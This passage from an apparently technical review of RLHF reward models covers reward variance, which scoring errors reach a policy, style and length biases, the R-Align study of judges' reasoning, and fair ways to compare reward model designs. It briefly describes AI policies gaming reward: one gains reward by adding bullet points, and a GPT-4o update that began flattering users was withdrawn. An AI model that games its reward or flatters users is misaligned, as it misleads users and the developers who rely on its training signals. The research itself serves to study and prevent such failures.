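After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because the deliberately squeezed model was included. High variance alone isn't enough. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and there was no matching gain in gold reward. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy, because variance depends on which answers a policy tends to write.

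The training algorithm affects how much this matters. GRPO standardises the scores within each group, so it would treat the two models in the example identically if a group contained only stories A, B and C.

### Which errors reach the policy

The formula for the logits also indicates which scoring mistakes do harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mistake on an answer the policy almost never writes has little effect, because the rate at which that answer's logit changes is multiplied by its tiny probability. Scoring a bad answer too high usually doesn't matter either if the score is still below the policy's average, because training will still make that answer less likely. The harmful mistakes are high scores for bad answers that the policy already writes fairly often.

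Some reward model errors even help the policy learn. Suppose a policy writes a brilliant story 1% of the time, a decent one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. Each story's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times the amount its reward exceeds that average, which is 0.01 × 1.44 for the brilliant story and 0.30 × 1.24 for the decent one, about 26 times as fast. The policy soon writes the decent story almost every time and rarely tries the brilliant one. A reward model that wrongly gave the decent story a low score would avoid this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long, though for a simplified policy with exact gradients.

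One study adjusted preference accuracy so that a wrong ranking counts against a reward model only if the bad answer scores above the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four policies, the adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4, and accuracy measures sometimes correlated negatively with the gain, so the adjusted measure can't replace training a policy to test the reward model.

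Biases towards length, agreement and format are hard to avoid because a policy's answers already vary in these features. Even a small bias can noticeably change the policy. Under the KL-penalised objective, a bonus $b$ for a feature multiplies the odds of that feature by $e^{b/\beta}$ in the optimal policy, other things being equal. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in Malik and colleagues' main PPO runs, a bonus of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4, so a feature found in 10% of answers would appear in 45%.

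In RM-Bench's easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs the wrong answer does. According to figures collected in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024 got 88.9% of the easy pairs right but only 42.1% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the V2 series dropped less, from 97.0% on easy pairs to 86.5% on hard ones. The smallest V2 model fell from 90.3% to 54.8%, so better data didn't remove the bias toward elaborate style at every size.

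The longer answers in *Nemotron-Cascade* and the misplaced answer format in RLAR, both described earlier, are examples of such errors reaching a policy. The best-known case of excessive agreement is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had begun to flatter users. OpenAI said that new reward signals, including users' thumbs-up ratings, had weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

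### Two judges with the same accuracy

Developers can look for these biases in the reasons that generative reward models write. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that were almost equally accurate on pairs from three benchmarks. Each was used to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following.

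Lai and colleagues attribute this to judges reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can earn reward by adding bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. To measure the problem, they had Gemini 3 Pro write or compile a reference judgement for each pair of replies, then check whether the judge's reasons matched it.

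| Test pairs | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Flawed reasons, Qwen3-14B | Flawed reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts whose reasons didn't match. The RewardBench 2 accuracies come from single pairs, where chance is 50%, so they aren't comparable with scores for choosing among four answers. The explanation is plausible, but the two judges differ in other ways. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy and RRM-32B comes from an older one, so the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found may have contributed.

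The remedy, also called R-Align, changes the reward used to train the judge. The judge gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, finds that its reasons match the reference, and 0 otherwise. The table compares this with no further training and with rewarding the verdict alone. Before reinforcement learning, the policy averaged 53.9 over eight benchmarks.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Flawed reasons | Policy's average |
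|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| 14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone made the larger judge more accurate but worsened the reasons it gave, and the policy hardly improved. R-Align produced the best policy with both judge sizes, but with the 14-billion-parameter judge, the whole gain came from three conversation benchmarks graded by language models. On the other five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, code and following precise instructions, the policy ended up scoring slightly lower than it had at the start.

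Lai and colleagues also report that the share of pairs on which a judge gives both the right verdict and sound reasons predicts the policy's average far better than accuracy does, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 compared with 0.22 to 0.38. Much of that difference comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the published figures for the other six judges give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the combined measure and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy alone. Checking the reasons still helps, but accuracy looks like a much better predictor than it does with all seven judges included.

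### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, come closer than most to isolating the effect of one part of the architecture, and they also train policies. They take FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry model based on Llama 3 8B, freeze its backbone and train a new head on ArmoRM's rating data. The head is a small diffusion model, the kind of network used in image generators. Guided by the answer's hidden state, it turns random noise into 19 ratings over ten steps. Different noise gives different ratings, so repeated samples can represent disagreement about an answer. The reward is the average over 32 samples.

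They used three reward models to train the same Tülu 3 8B policy, which began at 59.4 on MT-Bench and 1.0 on Arena-Hard v2.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Average of six benchmark scores | Policy on MT-Bench | Policy on Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 62.9 | 64.3 | 73.6 | 1.3 |
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 62.3 | 71.5 | 1.0 |
| Diffusion head | 65.6 | 66.2 | 74.8 | 2.0 |

ArmoRM had the highest RewardBench 2 score and produced the weakest policy. The reward models ranked in the same order as their policies when compared by the average of the six scores, but three models are too few to draw a strong conclusion. The diffusion head's lead over FsfairX on MT-Bench is also only 1.2 points.

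Even this comparison doesn't hold all the data fixed. FsfairX was trained on preferences without the ratings, and ArmoRM's router was trained on extra preference pairs. A fair test would use the same prompts, answers and labels for every design, counting labels written by AI models, and would put equal effort into tuning each design's training settings.

A comparison of reward model designs should also keep the backbone the same. Wang and colleagues describe a competing design, QRM, as having the same backbone as theirs, but the version in their results is based on Llama 3.1. A difference in backbone can matter more than a difference in the head. With the same preference data, Malik and colleagues' best reward model scored 64.9 on RewardBench 2 when they started from plain pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and 72.8 when they started from the Instruct version. The reward models' backbones should also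 be equally closely related to the policy. Otherwise, one design may win because it started from a more suitable model.

Compute comparisons have to count both training and scoring. The diffusion head scored 56.5 on RewardBench 2 with one sample and 65.6 with 32. The extra samples take fairly little compute because the large backbone runs only once, whereas a generative judge that votes 32 times has to generate 32 judgements. A useful control would give a simpler design, such as an ensemble, the same scoring time.

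Using the same KL coefficient $\beta$ with two reward models doesn't hold their policies to the same KL divergence if the models score on different scales. The optimal policy depends on $r/\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. To compare reward models fairly, researchers need to put the scores on a common scale, use the same training algorithm and compare gold reward at the same measured divergence. They also need the whole curve of gold reward against divergence, because which reward model gives the better policy can depend on when training stops, as with Fu and Xue's merged and unmerged reward models.

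The judge of the final policies should not have labelled the reward models' training data, and preferably should come from a different model family. Its scores also need a correction for length and some human checks. Razin et al. and Shang et al. both used ArmoRM as the gold reward, even though training with it produced the weakest of the three policies above. Both teams found similar patterns with a different gold model, which makes their conclusions more reliable. Each design also needs several training runs, because many reported gains, such as BayesianRouter's on AlpacaEval-2, are small enough to be due to chance.
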